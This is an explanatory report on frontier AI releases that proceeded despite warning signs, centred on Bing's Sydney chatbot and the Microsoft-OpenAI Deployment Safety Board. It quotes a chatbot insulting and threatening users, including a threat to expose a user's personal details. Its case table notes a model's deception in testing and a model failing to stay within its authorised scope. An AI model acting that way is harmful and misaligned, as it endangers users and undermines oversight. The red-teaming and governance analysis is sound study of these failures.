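# Frontier AI launches that went ahead despite internal warning signs

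## How a launch is decided and what counts as a warning sign

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The company that builds such a model tests it, reviews the results and then decides whether to release it to the public. Since 2023, several companies have released AI products after testers, reviewers, safety staff or early users had reported problems. Outsiders learn about these decisions from postmortems (an organisation's own written accounts of what went wrong), court records and journalism.

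A warning sign is a test result, tester's remark, staff objection or user report that people inside the company knew about before release and that suggested the product might misbehave or cause harm. Faults discovered only after release do not count, even if they seem obvious in hindsight. The decision owner is the person or body with authority to approve or stop the launch. Most of the difficulty in these cases arises because the people who see the warning signs are rarely the ones who decide whether to launch.

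### From a trained model to a launch candidate

Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text. A base model can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant, so developers use post-training to turn it into a product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a postmortem on a ChatGPT update, describes the usual post-training sequence. The model first learns from examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt, a set of reward signals scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Separate signals may represent correctness, safety, and whether users like the answer. The weight developers give each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

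At this stage, the training team produces nearly all the information. OpenAI's staff test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into one candidate. Good results for each adjustment are weak evidence about the combination, so the candidate needs its own tests. The team can stop a launch by not putting a candidate forward, which leaves little public record.

### Tests before release

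An offline evaluation is a test on a fixed set of prompts, without real users. Evaluation staff choose the prompts and report the scores. OpenAI's sets cover mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the company treats the scores as a proxy for usefulness. Offline evaluations are easy to run and repeat, but they miss any fault that nobody wrote a prompt to test.

In a spot check, or "vibe check", experienced staff talk with the model and judge how it behaves. They give an opinion, often without a numerical score. They can object to a launch, but OpenAI's 2025 account does not mention them having a veto.

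Staff also run safety evaluations to check whether the model would help a malicious user do direct harm and how it answers questions about suicide or health. If the model may be at the frontier, they test whether it could contribute to a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. The red teamers may be employees or outside experts. In a paper for the UK government's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described using some who play ordinary users with no bad intent. Red teamers repeat their attempts because a model can handle a prompt well once and badly the next time. Red teaming can show that a failure happens, but to learn how often, staff need systematic measurement over many prompts, which Microsoft treats as a separate task.

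A single report from a tester can look like a fluke and still be an early case of a fault that many users will meet. If a chatbot turns abusive in one conversation out of 10,000, a team that holds 500 conversations has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing the fault, while a service with a million conversations a day will produce about a hundred cases daily.

Testing with real users, who have no say in the launch decision, is usually the last step before general launch. A limited test gives the product to a small group, sometimes in one country. In an A/B test, some users get the new version and others the old, and analysts compare ratings and usage. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. These measures are all aggregates, but a limited test can also bring in complaints in users' own words, if somebody reads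 them and passes them on.

Failing a blocking evaluation stops a launch. Staff use tracking evaluations to compare successive models, and a poor score on one doesn't change the launch date. In spring 2025, OpenAI's blocking evaluations mostly covered direct harms by malicious users. The company also measured hallucination (the confident statement of falsehoods) and deception, but it used those results more to follow overall progress than to hold back a release. So before anyone ran the tests, OpenAI had already decided that a finding that a model misled people could affect a launch much less than a finding that it helped a criminal.

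### Who signs off

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's rules for handling risks of "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Staff compile the test results into a Capabilities Report and the planned protections into a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews both. It may recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or recommend different conditions or stronger safeguards.

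The committee only advises. The chief executive or a designee makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the committee's members and chair, and it can decide without the committee, which has no power to "filibuster". The board of directors can review a decision through its Safety and Security Committee and can reverse it. Any employee may raise a concern about a breach of the policy, but only the chief executive, the designee or the board can stop a launch.

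Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review frontier models before release. When Microsoft builds on one of OpenAI's models, it follows this with its own safety review of the product that contains the model. Other developers have comparable policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists recurring features that include conditions for halting development, timetables for evaluations, and some form of internal and external oversight, though each company takes its own approach.

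The public rules are much less detailed for faults less serious than mass casualties, such as flattery, insults or sexual talk. When OpenAI explained its decision to release the 2025 ChatGPT update, it wrote "we decided" without naming a person or body. This makes it hard to identify who owns the decision in cases where testers tend to object to the model's manner.

### Rollout, monitoring and rollback

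After approval, the company releases the product, often in stages so that a fault reaches only some users at first. Product and safety staff monitor usage, ratings and complaints. If something goes wrong, they can change the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model with each conversation. This is quick but may only partly correct the behaviour. They can also roll back to the previous version; one full rollback at OpenAI took about 24 hours. Neither remedy undoes harm already done to users. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, cannot recall the model.

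In 2026 OpenAI began to move some reviews earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argues for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run, when there may not yet be a launch candidate. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Outsiders also produce some of the evidence. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as organisations that will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards on site.

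It is less clear who now assesses catastrophic model risks at OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided its preparedness team's work among existing teams. OpenAI said it had not disbanded the team. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026.

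### Major launches and routine updates

The company's classification of a release determines how much of this process it goes through. For a major launch, OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on the model's testing, risks and safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, mentions GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5 among the releases for which OpenAI had published its findings on severe risks. A routine update changes a model already in service. OpenAI made five larger updates to GPT-4o in the year after its release in May 2024, all focused on personality and helpfulness.

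The Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and significant changes in how people can use an existing model. It also covers agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that substantially extend the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff use them. An incremental update is covered if it brings an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

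The test throughout is what a model can do. An update that greatly changes how a model treats people but adds no capabilities may therefore reach every user without the committee reviewing it. OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers models subject to the European Union's AI Act, but it depends on legal thresholds of computing power, which also don't measure how a model treats people.

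### Four ways a sign can fail to stop a launch

Sometimes nobody recognises a warning sign. A tester remarks that the model's tone has changed, or a user complains, and whoever receives the comment treats it as a matter of taste. The record would then contain the comment but no discussion of risk. The natural remedy is better tests and testers who know what to look for.

In other cases people recognise the sign, discuss the fault and judge it minor because they think it is rare, mild or easy to fix after release. A severity rating or a low-priority entry in a bug tracker, dated before the launch, would be good evidence of this. The judgement may have been reasonable given what they knew.

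People may also take a warning sign seriously but decide that something else outweighs it, such as strong user ratings, a rival's product or an announced launch date. In that case, the decision owner knew of the risk and accepted it. Minutes, emails and sworn testimony can establish this. A company's later statement about whether it weighed the concern is weaker evidence, because the company may prefer to present an oversight as a deliberate decision, or the reverse.

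Finally, the warning sign may never reach the decision owner. A manager may not pass on an objection, a summary may omit it, or the product may ship before the review takes place. To show this, an investigator must compare what staff wrote with what the decision owner received, and outsiders seldom get both. More testing would help little, because the company already had the information and the fault is in the reporting line.

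A single launch can involve several of these at once, for instance when one tester senses a problem, a colleague dismisses it and the executive hears only that the ratings were good. Any large launch probably produces a few worried remarks, and if nothing bad follows, no postmortem or lawsuit records them. The known cases can therefore show how a warning failed to stop a release, but they are a poor guide to how often such warnings turn out to be right.

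### Repeated acceptance

Normalization of deviance is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for a group coming to treat a repeated anomaly as acceptable because nothing bad has yet followed. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in January 1986. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Hond, 2025) recounts that the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters kept giving trouble, the shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan called the outcome a mistake rather than misconduct. She told Times Higher Education that actions she had first taken for violations turned out to be consistent with NASA's own rules.

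Showing the same process at an AI company would require a dated series of cases in which the same anomaly appeared in several tests or models and the company decided each time to accept it. The case would be stronger if the company had gradually loosened its limit, using each accepted result as the standard for the next. Overriding one tester before one launch is, at worst, a single misjudgement, and breaking a rule once to meet a deadline is not enough either.

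### The cases by date

Sources for these cases include postmortems and system cards, in which the company itself admits something; court filings, which may quote internal documents or merely make allegations; and press reports, which may rely on anonymous people. For GPT-6 Astra, the warning came from the developer's own tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not at first rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the higher of its two capability thresholds, in cybersecurity, and that it paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026.

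| Date | Product | Sign | Who raised it | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Bing Chat (Microsoft) | Hostile replies in a limited test | Early users | Public forum posts |
| March 2023 | Bard (Google) | False or dangerous answers; an adverse risk review | Staff testers and reviewers | Press report citing staff and internal documents |
| Early 2024 | AI companions (Meta) | Sexual conversations, with minors among the possible users | Safety staff | Press reports and court filings |
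| May 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Too little time for safety testing | Safety staff | Press report citing unnamed staff |
| April 2025 | GPT-4o update (OpenAI) | Behaviour that "felt" slightly off | Expert testers | Postmortem by OpenAI |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Deception by an early version | Apollo Research, an outside evaluator | System card |
| 2025–2026 | Grok (xAI) | Sexual content | Staff | Press reports |
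| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Critical cyber capability | The company's own evaluators | Statement by OpenAI |
| Autumn 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI), held back | Failure to stay reliably within its authorised scope | The company's own testers | Press report; account by OpenAI |

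## Bing Chat: what early users reported before the February 2023 launch

Microsoft opened a chatbot inside its Bing search engine to a first group of users on 7 February 2023, and within days some of them published insults and threats it had produced. Eleven weeks before the launch, a user in India had complained on Microsoft's support forum about a Bing chatbot that behaved in much the same way. How much that complaint counts against Microsoft depends on which model the user was talking to and who in the company read the post.

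### Sydney before the complaint

Microsoft began putting simple chatbots into Bing in 2017. *Microsoft has been secretly testing its Bing chatbot ‘Sydney’ for years*, Warren's history for The Verge, describes how the company moved from separate bots for individual websites to one general bot, code-named Sydney. Sydney began answering some Bing users in late 2020, with a notice that it was experimental. Users in India and China came across it in the first half of 2021, and later that year others noticed that it called itself Sydney.

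In summer 2022 OpenAI shared its next large language model with Microsoft. Microsoft's engineers connected the model to Bing's index and search results so it could answer questions about recent events, and called the combination Prometheus. People familiar with the early work told Warren that Sydney had "far less personality" until late 2022. The name Sydney therefore covers at least two quite different systems, and the change seems to have come shortly before the complaint.

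### The thread of 23 November 2022

A week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta started a thread titled "this AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, reports that the bot "became rude" after Gupta compared it with a humanoid robot called Sophia. When Gupta spoke of reporting it, the bot answered that nobody would listen or care, and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it called the idea futile and said Gupta was "either delusional or paranoid". Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, quotes another reply from the thread, in which the bot described itself as "perfect and superior" and "beyond your feedback".

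The bot also got facts wrong and argued with users who contradicted it. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* reports that when Gupta cited a tweet by Elon Musk about his purchase of Twitter, the bot dismissed the tweet as a hoax. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* describes an exchange dated 5 December in which the bot insisted that Parag Agrawal still ran Twitter and accused the user of spreading disinformation. A second user, who claimed to have had access from the second week of December to the first week of January, posted similar replies from the bot in the same thread.

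The users supplied these transcripts themselves. Mollman could not authenticate them, and Microsoft did not comment on Gupta's exchange when Fortune asked. But the thread was on Microsoft's website, dated November, before there were any February transcripts to imitate, and the company has since confirmed that it was testing a bot of that name in India. The forum is now offline, though Willison links to an archived copy. Gupta did provoke the bot. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* notes that the user swore at it and threatened to expose its behaviour as the argument went on.

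### The launch and the first ten days

Microsoft (2023) announced the new Bing as a limited preview on desktop computers. Anyone could try sample queries and join a waiting list for full access, and the company expected to admit millions of people in the following weeks. It described the underlying OpenAI model as more powerful than ChatGPT and customised for search. Warren's sources said Microsoft had planned the event for late February but brought it forward by a couple of weeks to counter Bard, Google's rival chatbot.

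Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, liked the chatbot at first. He told Allyn (2023), in *How Microsoft's experiment in artificial intelligence tech backfired*, that when he asked whether Microsoft should shut it down because some of its answers were full of errors, the chatbot insulted his face, teeth and posture, called him evil and compared him to Hitler. *Bing Unbound* collects similar cases, including a threat to publish a user's personal information and ruin their chances of getting a job or a degree. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot also failed basic questions about the current year and described future events in the past tense.

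In the best-known conversation, Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, talked with the chatbot for about two hours. It called itself Sydney, said it loved him and told him that he did not love his wife. When Roose tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake, the chatbot gave him sensible advice and then went back to declaring its love.

Microsoft had noticed the problem by then. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post on the preview's first week, the company wrote that in chats of 15 or more questions, replies could become repetitive or stray from the "designed tone". It explained that the model could lose track of which question it was answering in a long chat, and that it sometimes adopted the user's tone. Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting and that most people would never see it.

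On Friday 17 February, Microsoft limited every user to five turns a chat and 50 a day. Its post *The new Bing & Edge update on chat* defined a turn as one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and the model no longer had access to the earlier conversation. Few people were likely to miss the long chats, since by Microsoft's figures most users found their answer within five turns and only about 1 per cent of conversations ran to 50 messages or more. By 23 February, Microsoft had raised the limits to six turns a chat and 60 a day.

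### How closely the two records match

| | Forum thread, November–December 2022 | Preview, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Sidney" or Sydney | Sydney, in the chat with Roose |
| What preceded the hostility | Unfavourable comparison with a robot | Question about shutting the chatbot down |
| Insults | "Foolish", "hopeless", "paranoid" | "Ugly", "evil", a comparison with Hitler |
| Menace | "Irrelevant and doomed"; reporting would be useless | Threat to publish a user's personal details |
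| Facts | Denied that Musk had bought Twitter | Wrong about the current year |
| Declarations of love | None in the published extracts | Repeated, to Roose |

Gupta's and O'Brien's exchanges are very alike in that the user criticised the chatbot and it answered with personal abuse. The threats went further in February. In the published extracts, the November bot told the user that complaining was pointless but did not threaten to do anything in response. The intimacy was also new in February, as nothing quoted from the thread suggested that the chatbot would try to talk a journalist out of his marriage.

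Microsoft's explanation leaned heavily on Roose's case. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, told Allyn that the company "didn't quite predict that people would use the technology in this way". Its developers had not held hours-long personal conversations with the chatbot. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, similarly said in CBS News' *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT* that the model had gone wrong after two hours of a kind of conversation that Microsoft had not anticipated. That is a plausible explanation for Roose's case, but it doesn't explain why nobody was ready for a chatbot that turned abusive when a user criticised it, since at least one early user had already reported that behaviour.

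Microsoft's second explanation, that the model picked up the user's tone, fits the November thread better, given how Gupta wrote to it. But people lose their temper with software, and a tester told to be rude might well have found the fault quickly. A New York Times article that SupplyChainBrain republished described the wider trouble with probing, open-ended conversations as well known among AI researchers, though Microsoft was "not quite ready" for it.

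### Which model the user in India was talking to

When reporters asked about the name, Microsoft spokesperson Caitlin Roulston told The Verge that Sydney was "an old codename for a chat feature based on earlier models", which the company had begun testing in India in late 2020. She added that lessons from it had helped inform the new Bing. Her statement fits what users saw in 2021. She did not say which model was running in November 2022, so the statement does not establish that the system Gupta encountered was obsolete or had little connection to the February 2023 product.

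Several pieces of evidence point to the newer model. Microsoft had had it since the summer, and the change in Sydney's manner that Warren's sources described came at about the right time. Warren dates the rude replies to when Microsoft was testing Prometheus. Microsoft also confirmed, after first denying it, that a Bing test in India had used GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind Bing Chat. The confirmation followed a New Yorker investigation, relayed by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, into the test, which reportedly went ahead without clearance from the joint Deployment Safety Board.

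None of this shows that Gupta's session used GPT-4. *Sydney (Microsoft)* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of the Wikipedia article and so a weak source, dates the start of that test only to "sometime in the winter of 2022", which could mean a week or two after the complaint. Microsoft may also have run old and new versions at the same time for different users. The mistakes about Twitter don't identify the model either, because the training data for OpenAI's new model ended in 2021, well before Musk's purchase, and an older model would have had the same gap.

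Gupta was most likely talking to an early version of Bing Chat. A dated server log showing the model version would settle the question, and if one exists, Microsoft has it. It would still be unclear how much more training the model received between November and February, and how many people took part in the tests. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses months ago* dates the tests in India and Indonesia to sometime between November and January but does not give the number of users.

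If the chatbot was instead an older model, the complaint would be weaker evidence about the product that Microsoft launched. It would still have shown that a Bing chatbot could become hostile to a user who criticised it, and that was reason enough to check whether the new one did the same.

### What Microsoft can be shown to have known

A customer service representative for the company saw the complaint and replied in the thread, where another user had written that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) quotes her reply: "I'm not quite sure I understand your post. Is this regarding a Bing issue?" She apparently did not know that Bing had a chatbot in testing. If so, she had no reason to treat the post as a safety report, and quite possibly did not know whom to send it to.

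Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote on Twitter on 19 February that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year "with no one complaining", and that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". This was wrong, since the complaint was on Microsoft's own website, but it may well have been an honest account of what had reached him. He later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases in its analysis.

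That admission is the best evidence available on how Microsoft handled the feedback, because it came from a senior executive and made his team look careless. It also implies that the team analysed feedback from the tests. But Parakhin did not explain whether that analysis included forum posts or only the ratings and comments that users left inside the chat window. If it covered only the chat window, Gupta's complaint could have been lost without anyone on the launch team ignoring it. A forwarded support ticket or a summary of user feedback prepared for the launch decision would show how far the complaint got, but no such document is public.

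The Decoder claimed in its headline that Microsoft "knew" and launched the bot anyway, and Windows Central argued that the company had been either ignorant of its chatbot's behaviour or negligent in releasing it. The evidence supports ignorance better, at least for this complaint. The post may have gone unread or been misunderstood, and nothing made public about the thread shows that anyone weighed a known fault against the launch date.

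Matsakis makes a fairer criticism: she is willing to forgive executives who did not read a few forum posts, but thinks they should have known that chatbots tend to go wrong when users provoke them. Microsoft had learned this in 2016, when it released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that began producing racist messages, and took it offline in less than 24 hours. Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, called this a catalysing event. Smith has written that researchers, policy experts and engineers studied the new model's potential harms before release and built measurements for them. So Microsoft knew about the general danger and had people working on it, but it is unknown whether they ever tested for this particular fault.

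### OpenAI's reported warning

OpenAI, which built the model, may also have warned Microsoft. In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had cautioned Microsoft against rushing its technology into Bing without training it more. HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response centre, and TheWrap (*Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*) both covered the Journal's report.

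If the report is right, this warning was more serious than the forum post, because it came from people who understood the model and went to the company about to release it. But the report relies on unnamed sources describing a partnership that had become tense, and these accounts don't identify who at Microsoft received the warning. The warning was also a general one about training, so it doesn't show that OpenAI had seen the Indian transcripts or predicted what the chatbot would do to O'Brien.

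According to Techzine, Microsoft employees questioned the warning at the time because OpenAI had already released ChatGPT to the public. That is a reasonable complaint about double standards, but a weak argument about safety. Bing Chat ran on a different, newer model, and a good record for ChatGPT was little evidence of how that model would behave.

### The case for launching

Parts of Microsoft's defence of its decision are good. The February release was a preview, and the company had said it wanted criticism from users. It reported that 71 per cent of the ratings on AI-generated answers in the first week were a thumbs-up. Mehdi told Allyn that the disturbing chats were "literally a handful of examples" among many thousands, when the preview had about a million testers. Microsoft's staff could not have held that many conversations before the release. Scott told Roose that such things "would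 be impossible to discover in the lab", and he was probably close to right about rare faults in very long chats.

Microsoft also responded quickly. Smith told CBS News that the engineers had fixed the problem within 24 hours of learning about Roose's conversation. The response could fairly be timed from Microsoft's blog post describing the trouble with long chats, but that was only two days before the limits took effect, which is still fast. The fix was blunt. Lesley Stahl, the CBS interviewer, complained that the chatbot was no longer fun, and Warren found that it now refused many questions altogether.

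Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, was not persuaded, and told Allyn that this was not a responsible way to release a product that would deal with so many people. Microsoft's defence relies heavily on calling the preview "limited". The preview was small next to Bing's whole audience, but its million testers in more than 169 countries were a very large group to expose to a chatbot before finding out that it threatens people.

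A bigger problem with the argument that only real use can reveal such faults is that Microsoft had already tried real use. In India, it tested a chatbot with ordinary people outside the lab, and one of them reported its hostility on the company's forum. The test had revealed the fault, but the report had no effect. After the launch to a larger group, newspapers reported the same hostility, which made it hard for Microsoft to miss.

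A delay might not have helped. Keeping the original date in late February would have given the launch team two more weeks, but that would have made no difference if nobody on the team knew about the thread. It would have helped if someone had read the forum, because the eventual remedy was simple. Limiting the length of a chat requires no new model or further training, and by Microsoft's own figures it would not have affected most users. The company could have launched on the same day with the limit and relaxed it later. It is less certain that a five-turn limit would have protected a user like Gupta, since a bot that copies an angry user's tone may do so in fewer than fifteen questions.

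## Who had to approve: the Microsoft-OpenAI Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had been in place since 2021 when Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India. Former OpenAI executives, directors and staff have described three disputes about the board from late 2022 to late 2023. In one, Microsoft went ahead without the DSB's review. In the other two, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly gave colleagues a false account of what the DSB had approved or needed to see. The former OpenAI people complain that those responsible for looking for faults did not always get the chance to do so, and that the directors supervising Altman did not know this. None of them claims that an executive overruled the DSB after it found something dangerous.

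### How the DSB works

Microsoft described the DSB in two paragraphs of its paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit, dated 26 October 2023. Once a model reaches a capability threshold agreed by the two companies, the DSB reviews it before its first release or before "downstream deployment", which means its use inside another product, such as Bing. Staff at both companies prepare a file for the review that records how they identified, measured and addressed risks, and they add red teaming and outside evaluations where they think these appropriate. They draw on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, its internal rulebook, and on OpenAI's experience with earlier models.

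Part of the review is "model capability discovery", or finding out what a new model can do. Developers can't fully predict this from training. A model may be able to help with a chemical synthesis even though nobody trained it to, and reviewers who checked only for known dangers would miss this. Microsoft wrote that the DSB had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. It gave no dates, so it is unclear whether the DSB finished reviewing GPT-4 before the Bing preview opened in February 2023.

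Microsoft can add filters and instructions during its own later review of the product and measure whether they work. Its Responsible AI Council, co-chaired by Brad Smith and Kevin Scott, takes up difficult questions. A hard decision about Bing could therefore have involved the DSB, Microsoft's product reviewers and the Council, and Microsoft did not explain whose view would prevail if they disagreed.

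Microsoft's description also leaves out most of what an outsider would need to tell who decided whether to release a model. It did not name the DSB's members or say how many came from each company, how they voted, or what happened if the two sides disagreed. It did not give the thresholds or say who judged whether a model had reached one. It said that reaching a threshold leads to a review, but not that a model has to pass the review before release. People who worked at OpenAI talk about the DSB "approving" things, so they seem to have expected to need its consent, but this does not show whether it could block a launch.

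The reviews may also have been fairly rough. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was an OpenAI director from 2021 to 2023, testified that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that she described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. A review in 2022 could therefore have found a fault, but perhaps was not very likely to.

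Reporters sometimes confuse the DSB with OpenAI's board of directors, which oversaw the company for its controlling nonprofit and had the power to dismiss Altman. For example, Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman’s OpenAI ouster* (2025) reports that OpenAI released GPT-4 "without full board approval", and it is hard to tell which board this means.

### A red teamer goes to a director

The directors knew little about GPT-4 during its testing. Toner testified that they saw a demonstration of the model in summer 2022, according to extracts published by Heath (2026) in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. She thought the demonstration led one director, Adam D'Angelo, to take his responsibilities more seriously because the technology seemed to be advancing.

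That autumn Nathan Labenz, an outsider, tried to tell them more. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, he recounts that OpenAI gave him early access to the model in August 2022, when his company, Waymark, was a customer. The model amazed him, and he asked to join the red team. He tested it for two months, by his own count for 80 hours a week. The team had about 30 members, only half of them active, and OpenAI gave them little guidance.

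OpenAI had trained the early version to be purely helpful, and it did whatever the user asked. When Labenz played an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. OpenAI later supplied a version it expected to refuse dangerous requests, but that version still did not refuse when he asked how to kill as many people as possible.

Labenz nevertheless told OpenAI that he supported the launch, because he thought GPT-4 would do far more good than harm. He also told staff that they did not have the model "anywhere close to under control", and that without advances in safety the next generation might be too dangerous to release.

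When he asked whether OpenAI had set any preconditions for the release, staff would not tell him. The DSB had been in place since the previous year, and staff most likely could not discuss it with an outside tester. But without an answer, he could not know whether anyone would judge his findings against a standard, and he decided he had a duty to tell someone more senior.

Friends who worked on AI safety suggested that Labenz contact OpenAI's directors, who had authority over the chief executive. The director he reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 and heard that it was strong, but had never used it. Another red teamer told OpenAI about Labenz's conversations, and the company removed Labenz from the team for talking to outsiders. When the director looked into his concerns, OpenAI staff told her not to trust him. She thanked him and wrote that she would handle the matter internally.

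This is Labenz's own account, published in the days after the directors fired Altman, when many people were speculating about the reason. But it fits Toner's later testimony about the demonstration, and Labenz praised OpenAI at length in the same essay. The company also had an ordinary reason for removing Labenz, who had discussed an unreleased product with outsiders. He blamed the directors as well as Altman. He had obtained the model as a customer, while a director who was confident of getting access on request had not asked for it.

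A few weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT with the weaker GPT-3.5. This reassured Labenz because the company was trying its safeguards on a lesser model first, and they worked far better than those he had tested. The directors had no part in that decision. Toner testified that she learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, she described this as part of a broader pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication.

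### The three enhancements to GPT-4

Most of the evidence on the DSB became public because people wanted to know why the directors fired Altman in November 2023. He returned within days. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, covered the disputes in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman. More came out through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who accuses Altman and OpenAI of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. The parties took sworn depositions in 2025, and a jury in Oakland, California, heard parts of them in spring 2026.

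*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book, reports that in winter 2022 Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The directors saw the demonstration of GPT-4 that summer, so "winter 2022" presumably means the end of the year, a few months before OpenAI released the model publicly.

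The DSB decided whether to approve the enhancements, and Altman had to report its decision correctly to the directors. If Hagey's account is right, he told them that the DSB had approved two changes when it had not. That doesn't mean OpenAI released those changes without approval. They may have been waiting for review, or the DSB may have asked for more work. In that case nobody had bypassed the DSB, but Altman's statement deprived the directors of a chance to ask about changes it had not yet approved. If OpenAI released them without approval, the breach was much more serious.

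Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and a director from 2018 to 2023, confirmed the outline under oath. In the deposition that Heath quotes, a lawyer asked her whether each of six incidents had contributed to Altman's firing. Three of them concerned the DSB. When the lawyer asked about Altman's statement that the DSB had approved all three enhancements, McCauley answered, "Yes, that was a factor." But she was agreeing to the lawyer's description, so her answer is good evidence that the matter was important to her and weaker evidence of exactly what Altman had said.

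Neither the summary nor McCauley's answer identifies the enhancements or links them to any harm. Altman may also have made an honest mistake, since a chief executive who hears about many features could easily believe that three had been approved when only one had. The way to check would be to compare the DSB's decisions with what he told the directors.

Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that Altman could always come up with an "innocuous-sounding explanation", and that after years of this the four directors who fired him could no longer believe what he told them (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Her account gives a reason for their loss of confidence in him, but it can't establish which of his explanations were false.

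### The test in India

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, left after the company dissolved her team at the end of 2024. She testified that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the DSB had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). Hagey's book contains the same claim. McCauley agreed in her deposition that Altman's failure to tell the directors about the India test was another reason for his firing.

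Of the three disputes, only this one has good evidence that a company gave the public a model without the DSB's review. Microsoft ran Bing and carried out the test, so in practice it decided to start without that review. The former directors mainly blame Altman for not telling them. That failure is more serious if he knew beforehand and let OpenAI's partner skip a joint safeguard than if Microsoft bypassed him too and told him only afterwards. McCauley's one-word answer does not settle when he found out. Business Today, drawing on Hagey's book, reports that the directors learned of the test informally.

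Microsoft may have thought of the test as a step towards release rather than a release. Its 2023 paper listed gradual release among the safety measures for Bing Chat, because Microsoft could then deal with problems before most people had the product. This is a fair argument for small tests, but not for holding one before the review. Microsoft says the DSB's review comes before a model's first release or downstream deployment, and giving even a few members of the public access to GPT-4 in Bing was a downstream deployment. The rule may have been looser in 2022, as the companies were still refining the process.

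Labenz had been using GPT-4 since August, so Business Today goes too far when it also calls the test the model's first deployment outside OpenAI's controlled environment. But Labenz knew he was testing an unfinished model and had OpenAI staff to report to, while the user in India who complained about Bing's chatbot in November 2022 had only Microsoft's support forum.

If that user was talking to the GPT-4 version, the hostile replies were one result of the test. They were unpleasant, but there is no report of a serious injury, and a DSB review might not have prevented them. Microsoft's experts red-teamed the model with OpenAI and then the product in many rounds before the February preview, and the chatbot still insulted people. A review could still have helped indirectly. If DSB members had known about the test, they could have asked what users were saying before Microsoft opened the product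 to more people, and the complaint would have had a better chance of reaching someone who understood it.

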